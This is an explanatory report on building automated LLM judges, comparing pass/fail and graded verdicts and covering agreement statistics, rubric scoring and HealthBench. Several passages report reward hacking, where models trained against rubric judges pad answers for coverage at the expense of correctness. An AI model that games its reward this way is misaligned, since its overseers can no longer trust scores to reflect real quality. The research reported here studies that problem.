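# Designing automated LLM evaluators: pass/fail or graded verdicts, and how many judges to use

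## What an automated evaluator does and which choices its builder makes

An automated LLM evaluator is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of another one. Its builder writes a prompt containing a question, a system's answer, and a description of a good answer. The model replies with a verdict such as "pass", "fail" or "4 out of 5". Researchers call the method "LLM-as-a-judge", and the judge is the model together with its prompt. Companies use judges to test chatbots and software agents before and after release. AI laboratories also use them to rank models and train new ones.

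Many outputs need no judge, because a program can compare a number with an answer key or run unit tests on a piece of code. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends such deterministic checks wherever possible because they are fast, cheap and reproducible. They become unreliable when a correct answer can take more than one form, which can happen even with numbers. The CORE-Bench benchmark's grading rule, for example, penalized "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% at first and 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave it a less restrictive setup.

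Prose is even harder to evaluate automatically. BLEU and ROUGE, the older automatic metrics for translations and summaries, count the words that an output shares with a reference text, but an answer can share nearly all its words with the reference and still get the one important fact wrong. Human graders notice such errors, but they are slow and too expensive for most teams to use on every version of a product.

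Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for LLM judging. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, gave GPT-4 a definition of a quality such as coherence, had the model write its own evaluation steps, and asked for a score from 1 to 5. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability of each. On a set of news summaries, the resulting scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.514 (1 means identical orderings, 0 means unrelated ones), against 0.165 for a version of ROUGE. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked GPT-4 to choose between two chatbots' answers. Its choices matched human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

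### One judging call, step by step

The running example is a support chatbot for an online shop. A customer bought headphones 20 days ago, opened them and dislikes them. She asks whether she can send them back and when she will get her money. The shop accepts opened goods for 30 days, deducts a 10% fee, and pays refunds within seven working days. The chatbot says it is sorry the headphones disappointed her, confirms that she can return them within 30 days, and gives the correct seven-day limit for the refund, but it doesn't mention the fee.

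To judge this answer, the builder first puts together the prompt: the customer's message, the chatbot's answer, the shop's policy and a rubric, which is the set of criteria with descriptions of the possible verdicts. Four criteria will do here:

- Accuracy: every factual statement in the answer agrees with the policy.
- Completeness: the answer contains what the customer needs in order to decide.
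- Policy compliance: the chatbot promises nothing and requests nothing that the shop's rules forbid.
- Tone: the wording is polite and suits a disappointed customer.

The model then generates text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the step as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the output under judgment, $C$ is the surrounding prompt, $\oplus$ joins the two, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting evaluation. The $P$ stands for a probability distribution over texts, so the same prompt can produce a pass on one occasion and a fail on the next.

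Most builders ask for reasoning along with the verdict. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for judging with rubrics, requires a short explanation for every verdict so that people can audit it. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these explanations are after-the-fact rationalizations, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether extra reasoning improves verdicts.

Next, ordinary software has to find the verdict in the text, which is a common source of silent errors. Gu and colleagues point out that a rule searching for "Response 1 is better" will miss "The better one is response 1". Builders therefore prescribe a fixed format or restrict the words that the model can generate. Anthropic also advises letting the judge give a reply such as "Unknown" when the prompt lacks the necessary information.

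Last comes the combination into a score. With a weight $w_i$ for each criterion and a value $v_i$ of 1 for "met" and 0 for "unmet", the usual formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the shop gives accuracy and policy compliance a weight of 3 each, completeness 2 and tone 1. The headphones answer meets every criterion except completeness, so it scores 7/9, or 0.78. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights for specific faults. These reduce the numerator but don't change the denominator, and the formula raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. Under a stricter rule that passes an answer only if it meets every criterion, the same four verdicts produce a fail.

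### Three choices

The builder first decides what form the verdict takes. A binary verdict on completeness has to be "unmet", since the answer leaves out the fee. A graded rating from 1 to 5 might be a 3, which separates this answer from one that ignores the question altogether. If the shop converts the 3 to 0.5 and keeps the other verdicts as they were, the score rises from 0.78 to 0.89. The graded scale also requires someone to write down how a 3 differs from a 2 or a 4.

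The builder's second decision is whether to judge the criteria together or separately. Whole-rubric judging covers all four criteria in one call, while per-criterion judging, which Anthropic recommends, uses a separate call for each. A single call risks a halo effect, in which the judge's overall impression influences the separate ratings. For example, a warm apology might raise the rating for accuracy.

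The builder must also decide how many judges to use. One model can judge once, one model can judge several times (repeated judging), or several different models can vote as a panel. With $N$ judges and $M$ separately judged criteria, each output requires $N \times M$ calls, so three judges and four criteria mean 12 calls for the headphones answer. A test set of 500 answers then requires 6,000 calls, compared with 500 for a single judge that applies the whole rubric at once.

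### Judging one output or comparing two

The judge described so far sees one output at a time. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues noted that a single score may miss small differences between two answers, and that scores may shift more than preferences do when the judge model changes. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 10 chatbots make 45 pairs. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a practitioner's review by Yan, finds comparison more reliable for subjective qualities such as tone and persuasiveness, and direct scoring better suited to objective ones. Faithfulness to the shop's policy is objective, and the more faithful of two answers may still get the policy wrong.

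A forced choice can also produce a winner when the answers hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave paired answers scores that differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. They still picked winners, and on many near-tied questions the winner changed when they judged again. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), superficial features that judges tend to like flipped preferences in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in 9%. Neither format is better in every case, but the rest of this report is mainly about single outputs, because a team that must decide whether an answer is good enough often has nothing to compare it with.

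### What the verdict is for

The right design depends on how the verdict will be used. In the simplest case, the shop uses verdicts to decide whether to block a release. Before every update, it tests the chatbot on a set of questions that the chatbot already handles well. Anthropic calls such a set a regression eval and expects a pass rate close to 100%, so any drop signals a fault. For this purpose, the judge has to pass or fail each answer correctly.

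The shop can also use verdicts to track a trend, for instance by judging a sample of conversations every week. A judge that is somewhat too strict does little harm here, as long as its strictness stays the same. A steady tendency to score lower or higher than a reference is called severity.

Something similar applies when the goal is to rank systems, since only the order counts. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade three AI research assistants on 65 questions with 931 criteria. One judge gave average scores of 0.69, 0.62 and 0.58, and the other gave 0.81, 0.77 and 0.62. The second judge was more lenient with all three systems but ranked them in the same order. The gap between the top two was statistically significant only in the first judge's scores, so a different choice of judge could have left first place undecided.

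Finally, a score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded behavior more frequent. The model adapts to whatever the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model this way, and its average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When a different judge graded freshly generated answers, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. Because both the judge and the answers had changed, the experiment doesn't establish how much of the original gain was specific to the first judge.

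### Reliability and validity

For judges, reliability mainly means how consistently verdicts repeat when the judging is rerun. Validity is how well the verdicts measure what they are meant to measure. Reliability does not guarantee validity. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairwise comparisons. One of them, the small open model Qwen 3 8B, repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.992 out of 1. But it also favored answers based on their position in the prompt, which moved the win rate 19 percentage points away from an even split. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct labels, it was right 64.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

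Researchers in health and education often use "reliability" in another sense. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* defines it as the ability to tell people or objects apart, which statisticians express as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between them. This coefficient depends on the set of outputs as well as on the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example of a seemingly mediocre coefficient of 0.52, which a scorer that made no errors would also have received on those responses.

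### Measuring agreement with people

The simplest check on validity is exact agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge and a human give the same verdict. It can be very misleading. If people pass 90 of 100 chatbot answers, a judge that passes all 100 agrees with them 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 bad ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

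Here $p_o$ is the exact agreement, and $p_e$ is how often the two raters would agree by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each verdict. For the judge that passes everything, $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, and kappa is zero. A second judge passes 86 of the 90 good answers and fails 6 of the 10 bad ones. Its exact agreement is 92%, only two points higher, but $p_e$ falls to 0.82 and kappa rises to 0.56.

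Real judges show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, agreed with the labels on 66.7% of items, with a kappa of 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, reached 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.88. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a medical study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

Kappa falls when one verdict is much more common than the other, even if the judge is just as accurate. A judge that is right about 90% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are good, 0.59 if 90% are, and 0.24 if 98% are. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the effect becomes noticeable once the more common category exceeds about 60%. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes an extreme case in which kappa is negative despite high agreement. Anyone who reports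 kappa for a chatbot that rarely fails should therefore include the pass rate and the judge's separate results on good and bad answers (its sensitivity and specificity).

Plain kappa is too harsh for graded ratings because it treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. Its common quadratic form squares the distance between the ratings, so a one-point gap gets a penalty of 1 and a four-point gap gets a penalty of 16. Near misses can be common. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash rate chatbot conversations on four graded criteria, it matched the reference label exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the criterion, but came within one step in 85% to 93%.

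Two further measures treat ratings as numbers. Normalized mean absolute error (nMAE) is the average distance between the judge's rating and the human one, divided by the length of the scale. The intraclass correlation (ICC) relates the differences between outputs to all the variation in the ratings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the absolute-agreement form, which for a single rater is

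$$ICC(A,1) = \frac{V_O}{V_O + V_R + V_E}$$

Here $V_O$ is the variance between outputs, $V_R$ the variance between raters and $V_E$ the remaining variance. With $n$ outputs and $k$ raters, the estimates are $V_E = M_E$, $V_R = (M_R - M_E)/n$ and $V_O = (M_O - M_E)/k$, where each $M$ is the corresponding mean square from an analysis of variance. Because $V_R$ is in the denominator, a constant offset between judge and human lowers the result, whereas ordinary (Pearson) correlation ignores it.

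Two invented sets of four answers, rated from 1 to 5, show how far the measures can diverge:

| Human ratings | Judge ratings | Correlation | nMAE | ICC(A,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0.00 | 0.125 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the judge is always exactly one point too strict. In the second, its average error is half as large, but its ratings don't indicate which answers people preferred. The error looks small only because all four answers are good, which leaves little room to be wrong. The ICC also has a consistency form, which ignores constant offsets and would be 1.00 in the first row. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both forms, because a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value shows a systematic bias between raters.

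How much that bias matters depends on how the ratings are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of human ratings, notes that constant differences between raters have little effect on who ranks first or last but do affect who clears a fixed cut-off. The judge in the first row could safely rank two versions of the shop's chatbot. But if the shop released only versions with an average rating of at least 4, the same judge would block one that people rate at 4.5. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports a separate kappa for the pass mark alongside correlation and absolute error, because a judge whose scores correlate highly with the examiners' can still disagree with them about which answers pass.

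## The case for pass/fail verdicts

Hamel Husain, an engineer who advises companies on evaluating AI products, argues for binary verdicts in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), a short article on hamel.dev. He thinks the extra levels of a 1-to-5 scale usually cause more problems than they solve, although engineers often choose the scale because it seems to carry more information and show gradual improvement. The difference between a 3 and a 4 is subjective, so people who label the same answers draw the line in different places and lose time debating it. Labelers who are unsure tend to pick the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. Husain also argues that graded ratings need larger samples to detect a difference, a claim tested with a calculation in the next section.

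A labeler who gives the headphones answer a 3 for completeness is hiding in the middle. The score records that something is missing, but the shop still hasn't decided whether customers should receive such answers. With a pass/fail question, somebody has to decide whether the chatbot may leave out a 10% fee, and the shop can then write that decision into the judge's prompt.

Most of Husain's points concern human labelers. They matter for LLM judges because builders test judges against human labels, and inconsistent labels make those tests unreliable. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models also have trouble distinguishing adjacent scale points. Husain argues from experience and gives no measurements.

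Willison (2024), in *30th October 2024*, summarizes an earlier post in which Husain recommended that one domain expert judge, yes or no, whether each output achieved the desired outcome. Husain also wants the expert to write a critique explaining each verdict, which preserves the detail that a scale might capture. He prefers one expert to several because a single person's standard is more consistent. That standard may also be idiosyncratic, which consistency alone won't reveal.

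The grocery delivery company Instacart also chose binary verdicts for LACE, the judge for its customer-support chatbot. LACE reads a whole chat session and returns True or False on criteria in five areas: query understanding, answer correctness, chat efficiency, client satisfaction and compliance. Software combines these verdicts into a total for the session. According to Wu's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* (June 2025), binary verdicts were more consistent in Instacart's experiments than scores on a 1-to-10 scale, matched human judgment better and needed less work on the prompts.

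Wu gives no figures for that comparison, but the post reports over 90% accuracy on criteria that require knowledge of Instacart's business and near-perfect accuracy on professionalism. Instacart got these results from a setup in which one model instance criticizes the chatbot, another defends it and a third decides, so the results don't isolate the effect of the binary format.

In one session, a customer asked the chatbot to continue where they had left off, and it repeated its previous message word for word. LACE marked failures for lost context and inefficiency, and Instacart's developers used those verdicts to change how the chatbot handles such requests. A single low score for the session would have given them less information, but separate graded ratings for context and efficiency could have revealed the same fault.

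### Building a graded score from binary checks

A team can follow gradual progress without a graded scale. Husain suggests replacing a 1-to-5 rating of factual accuracy with a list of expected facts, each present or absent. For the headphones question, the list could be:

- The customer can still return the headphones.
- The shop accepts them even though she has opened them.
- The return period is 30 days.
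- The shop deducts a 10% fee.
- The refund arrives within seven working days.

The chatbot's answer contains four of the five facts, if its general confirmation that she can return the headphones also covers the opened box. Anyone who sees "4 of 5" can look up which fact is missing.

However, the list covers only which facts the answer includes, not whether the rest of it is true. An answer with all five facts and an invented promise of free return shipping would get full marks. The weighted score of Rao and Callison-Burch can prevent this by giving false promises a negative weight. Suppose each fact is worth 2 points and a false promise subtracts 4. The headphones answer earns 8 of 10 possible points, or 0.80. With the invented free shipping, it would score (8 − 4)/10, or 0.40. A rubric that lists only faults has no positive points to divide by, so Rao and Callison-Burch start such a score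 at 1 and subtract each fault's share of the total penalty.

Other designers handle faults differently. Where Rao and Callison-Burch raise a negative score to 0, some set no lower limit for a single answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, award points for every fault that the answer avoids and divide by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. The choice makes a visible difference:

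| Answer | Limited to 0–1 | No lower limit | Points for avoided faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headphones answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| The same answer with a false promise | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| An apology with no facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| An apology with a false promise | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.00 |

With the lower limit, a useless answer and a misleading one get the same score. Awarding points for avoided faults gives them different scores, but an answer that tells the customer nothing then gets 0.29.

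### Why adding checks makes the score more reliable

One pass/fail check is a crude measure of quality, but the sum of several can be much better. The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, shows by how much:

$$R_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

Here $k$ is the number of checks and $r$ is the average correlation between pairs of checks across the outputs. $R_k$ is the reliability of their sum, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences.

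The formula follows from adding variances. If each check has a variance of $\sigma^2$, the sum of $k$ checks has a variance of $k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2$. The part the checks share contributes $k^2 r\sigma^2$, which grows with the square of $k$, while their separate errors partly cancel. Dividing the shared part by the total gives the formula.

If checks correlate with one another at 0.3, reliability rises from 0.30 with one check to 0.68 with five, 0.81 with ten and 0.90 with twenty. A correlation of 0.3 can be close to the maximum for binary checks, because different pass rates limit how strongly they can correlate. If outputs pass one check 50% of the time and another 90% of the time, the highest possible correlation is 0.33.

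The calculation assumes that the checks correlate because they measure the same quality. If a warm apology influences all ten verdicts, the correlation and the computed reliability both rise, but the score becomes less valid. Checks for facts about a return policy may hardly correlate, since an answer can easily mention the deadline and omit the fee. With a correlation of 0.1, ten checks reach a reliability of only 0.53. Such a list can still serve as an inventory of requirements, but its total is a poor measure of any general quality. The formula also applies to sums of graded ratings, so it gives no reason to prefer binary checks over an equal number of graded ones.

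### HealthBench, a large binary rubric

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well models handle conversations about health. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries (*Dissecting HealthBench*). A language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations, and OpenAI filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency (*Medmarks*, 2026). Physicians then wrote a separate rubric for each conversation.

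Every criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. For example, in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The paper uses roughly 3,500 questions with a median of 12 criteria each, and about 30% of the criteria describe content to avoid.

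The judge sees the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and says whether the answer meets that criterion. A typical conversation takes 10 to 20 judging calls, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version for the UK government's open-source testing software. Software adds the points for the criteria met and divides the sum by the total positive points available. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a single conversation can score below zero, every conversation counts equally, and only the final average is limited to the range from 0 to 1.

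OpenAI checked the judge against 60,896 physician verdicts, each marking a criterion as met or unmet. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the original judge, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against these verdicts. The F1 for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge matched. Macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "unmet", so both verdicts count equally even though physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met.

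Physicians match each other about as well as LLM judges match physicians. On a sample of 3,000 examples, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.681 against each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, found that physicians scored higher than its judges on a subset of 52 English cases, with 0.728 against each other compared with 0.667 to 0.674 for the judges.

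This is a modest standard, because physicians who assessed the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in individual strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers, and split on borderline ones. Each physician had to answer yes or no, as Husain recommends, but this did not give them a shared standard. OpenAI's check covered only 34 general criteria, so it provides little evidence of the judge's accuracy on the thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

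### Pass marks and near misses

A pass mark needs a justification. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 binary criteria per case. Its authors object to simple averages because these can reward scattered partial correctness in answers that omit important safety checks. Their score gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria, and increasing credit from there on. To set the threshold, they had physicians answer 285 cases and a separate group of physicians grade the answers, which met 10.19 criteria on average.

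That is a better justification than picking a round number, but the threshold is still debatable. The physicians' answers met a median of 9 criteria, so at least half of them would have received no credit. Because all 30 criteria count equally, an answer can also earn credit by meeting 10 minor ones while missing the most important. The threshold lowers scores considerably. Eleven models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% once it applied.

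Each separate check also has a threshold, so a near miss fails just as a large error does. If the shop's chatbot promises a refund within eight working days instead of seven, it fails the check, as it would if it promised 80. A developer who gets the chatbot from 80 days down to eight sees no improvement in the score. The builder can add another check, such as whether the stated limit is within two days of the correct one, but only for near misses that someone has thought of.

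Judges also pass answers that nearly meet a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In another 18%, the judge had inferred a statement that the answer never made. A judge could make that kind of error with the headphones answer, which never explicitly mentions the opened box. Builders can reduce such errors by giving each requirement its own check and specifying whether an implied statement counts.

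### Coverage and quality

A long checklist can reward answers for including as much as possible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges this problem in HealthBench, where longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria even when the extra length makes them less useful. OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points, on a 100-point scale, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, fell from 64.2 to 50.9, which moved it from first to last among the five OpenAI models compared.

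The problem gets worse when the checklist is used as a training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical and scientific rubrics, using a judge that agreed with stronger models on 92% of criteria. Judges that applied the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less correct, concise and relevant.

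*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern and a partial remedy. After training with an ordinary checklist reward, a model's answers to HealthBench questions won only 22.1% of comparisons with the original model's answers. The win rate rose to 74.1% when the reward also depended on the share of sentences that were both necessary and factually correct. The added verdicts on necessity and correctness were also binary, so the problem was mainly what the original checklist left out.

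No checklist can anticipate every error, however. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single medical errors into answers to HealthBench questions and scored both versions with the same rubric. The most common result was a tie. Counting each tie as half a win, the original beat the altered version 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the errors judged, in 80.3% of their assessments, that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, because a rubric's author can't list every wrong number in advance.

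A general criterion such as "contains no medical errors" covers more possible errors but depends on the judge's own knowledge. Farrow and colleagues also tried a separate fact-check with web search on 380 pairs whose rubric scores were tied. The fact-check identified the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of the pairs, and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the unaltered answers, and nobody knows how many of those claims were wrong without further checks.

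### Qualities that don't split into checks

Instacart had the most trouble with conciseness. People disagreed about how short an answer should be, and the models applied stricter standards than people did. Wu says the company kept the criterion only as a rough signal of large or unexpected changes, because refining it wasn't worth the effort. Related criteria were also hard to separate, so one fault in a conversation could produce several failures. Subtracting points for each failure would count the same fault more than once.

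Pass/fail checks for a word limit and repeated sentences are an imperfect substitute for judging conciseness. An answer can pass both and still make a refund date hard to find among polite filler, and a complicated question may need more words than the limit allows. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend pass/fail criteria where the builder can defend a threshold and graded criteria where the steps between levels are meaningful.

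## The case for graded ratings

Graded ratings record how far an answer is above or below the pass mark. Pass/fail verdicts discard this information, so a team that uses them needs more test questions to detect the same improvement.

### What a cut-off costs

Suppose the shop compares two versions of its chatbot on $n$ answers each. The quality of the answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the new version is better on average by a small amount $\delta$. If the judge reports the quality of each answer exactly, the expected difference between the two averages is $\delta$, and its variance is $2\sigma^2/n$. The chance of detecting the difference depends on the square of the first divided by the second:

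$$\frac{n\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Now suppose the judge only passes or fails each answer at a fixed cut-off. The improvement pushes a thin slice of answers over the line. The size of that slice is $h\delta/\sigma$, where $h$ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. With a pass rate of $p$, the difference between the two pass rates has a variance of $2p(1-p)/n$, so the ratio becomes

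$$\frac{n h^2\delta^2}{2\sigma^2 p(1-p)}$$

Dividing this by the first ratio gives the share of the information that survives the cut:

$$\frac{h^2}{p(1-p)}$$

At the median, $h = 1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and $p = 1/2$, so the share is $2/\pi$, or about 64%. The shop then needs $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times as many answers to reach the same precision. The loss grows as the cut-off moves away from the middle:

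| Share of answers that pass | Information kept | Answers needed, compared with exact ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 22% | 4.5 times |
| 98% | 12% | 8.4 times |

Detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 390 answers per version with exact ratings. With pass/fail verdicts, it takes about 620 if half of all answers pass and about 1,150 if 90% do. When ratings are rounded to a five-point scale, the average rating keeps about 89% of the information if the judge uses all five levels equally often.

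These figures describe a small shift in the whole distribution. Regression evals are usually run to catch a different kind of change, such as a bug that makes the chatbot invent a refund rule in 5% of its answers. A fault like this clearly lowers the pass rate but may hardly change the average rating.

*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) calculates the same loss for correlations. In its example, a study needs 84 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30. Splitting one variable at its mean raises that number to 133. Splitting both, as a team does when it checks a pass/fail judge against pass/fail human labels, is like discarding about 60% of the cases. Cohen expected somewhat smaller losses in real data, which are never exactly normal.

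*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) examines the problem of reducing numerical measurements to two categories, particularly in studies that split a sample at the median into a "high" and a "low" group. The problem persists in medical research. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) reports on 21,435 randomized trials, two thirds of which had a binary outcome. Those trials had larger samples on average than the ones with numerical outcomes, yet also larger standard errors and fewer significant results. Some binary outcomes, such as death, have no finer scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dichotomization.

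### When the finer rating carries more error

This calculation shows the opposite of Husain's claim that graded ratings need larger samples. The result still holds when the judge's impression of an answer contains random error, as long as the error is the same under both formats. Cohen points out that the loss applies to noisy scores just as it does to perfect ones.

Husain can still be right if asking for a finer rating adds error of its own. If the graded ratings contain extra random error with a variance of $v\sigma^2$, which the pass/fail verdicts don't have, the graded ratings keep $1/(1+v)$ of the information. This equals $2/\pi$, the share that a pass/fail cut at the median keeps, when $v$ is 0.57. If answer quality has a standard deviation of one point on the judge's scale, the median cut does better only when the extra error has a standard deviation above about 0.76 points. With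 a 90% pass rate, that threshold rises to about 1.4 points.

Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, found the same condition in simulated questionnaires with between 2 and 100 answer options. When the error didn't depend on the number of options, accuracy rose as options were added and leveled off somewhere between 5 and 10. When each added option brought more error, the best number was 7, 5 or 4, depending on how fast the error grew. Four options beat two even at the fastest growth they simulated, though faster growth could still favor two.

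Some researchers defend reducing graded ratings to two categories because they think the original scale is too imprecise to justify its separate levels. Cohen replies that this adds to the existing error by treating unequal cases as equal. This argument applies to simplifying ratings already collected, but it doesn't settle whether a judge should give a pass/fail verdict from the start, since the simpler question may produce fewer mistakes.

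The calculation also assumes that quality is continuous, but some criteria are binary. The chatbot either mentions the 10% fee or it doesn't, so the middle points on a five-point scale would have no meaning.

### What survey researchers found

Psychologists have studied the number of scale points for a century, mostly with questionnaires. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings.

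The correlation between the two rounds was 0.86 to 0.89 for scales with two to four points. It peaked at 0.94 with eight and nine points and fell to 0.90 with 101. Validity followed a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 for the shortest scales and 0.87 to 0.89 for the others, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The validity test was also weak, because it compared the ratings with the respondents' own overall rating in the same questionnaire.

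Later studies confirm that more response options improve reliability but cast doubt on whether they improve validity. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019) randomly assigned 1,358 students to different versions of a personality test. Precision was lower with two to five options and didn't improve beyond six, but the test's correlations with outside measures didn't follow that pattern. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?* (Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with samples of 893 and 1,213 people and again found no systematic effect on validity.

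In the most informative test, Hubatka, Cígler and Elek's *Spurious Reliability Increase?* (2026), 846 people answered a questionnaire about their height, with 2, 6 or 10 options per question. A sample question in *How do questionnaires measure?* (2026), an account from the researchers' own institute, INPSY, asks whether the person is tall enough to play basketball or volleyball. Six and ten options made the scores more reliable than two did, but no better at predicting actual height. Hubatka and colleagues suspect that the extra consistency comes from people's habits in using a scale. For example, someone who likes extreme answers will keep choosing them, which makes the scores more consistent but not more accurate. INPSY suggests that adding questions may improve a questionnaire more than adding options does.

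These numbers may not apply directly to LLM judges. Preston and Colman labeled only the two ends of each scale, whereas a judge's prompt can describe every level. One common explanation for the seven-point optimum is the limit of human short-term memory, and people get bored filling in long questionnaires, but a model may not have either problem. When people rate themselves in a survey, differences in their response habits mix with real differences between them, whereas a single LLM judge rates every output, so a constant habit affects all the ratings alike.

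Models differ in how much of a rating scale they use. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several judges rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while Alibaba's Qwen models put most of their scores close to 10. A judge that scores this way is effectively using far fewer than ten levels. Not all judges have this problem. When 25 judges rated coherence on a five-point scale in *JudgeSense* (2026), 13 used all five points and the other 12 used four. Determining whether the extra levels help requires experiments on judges themselves, such as those that compare 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales.

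### Reading a score from the judge's probabilities

A judge's written score is only part of what the model computes. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. At the point where the judge writes its score, a builder can read off the probabilities of "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5" and average the scores with those weights:

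$$\text{expected score} = \sum_i s_i \, p(s_i)$$

This weighted average comes from *G-EVAL*, which popularized the method for LLM judges. Liu and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's token probabilities, so they estimated them by asking for the score repeatedly. *SAGEval* (2024) explains that the method is meant to counter judges' common tendency to give scores that cluster on a few values and produce ties.

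Suppose the shop's judge rates the overall quality of two answers. The first is the headphones answer, and the second adds the fee in its last line. The judge writes "4" both times, but with different probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fee | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| With the fee | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4.3 |

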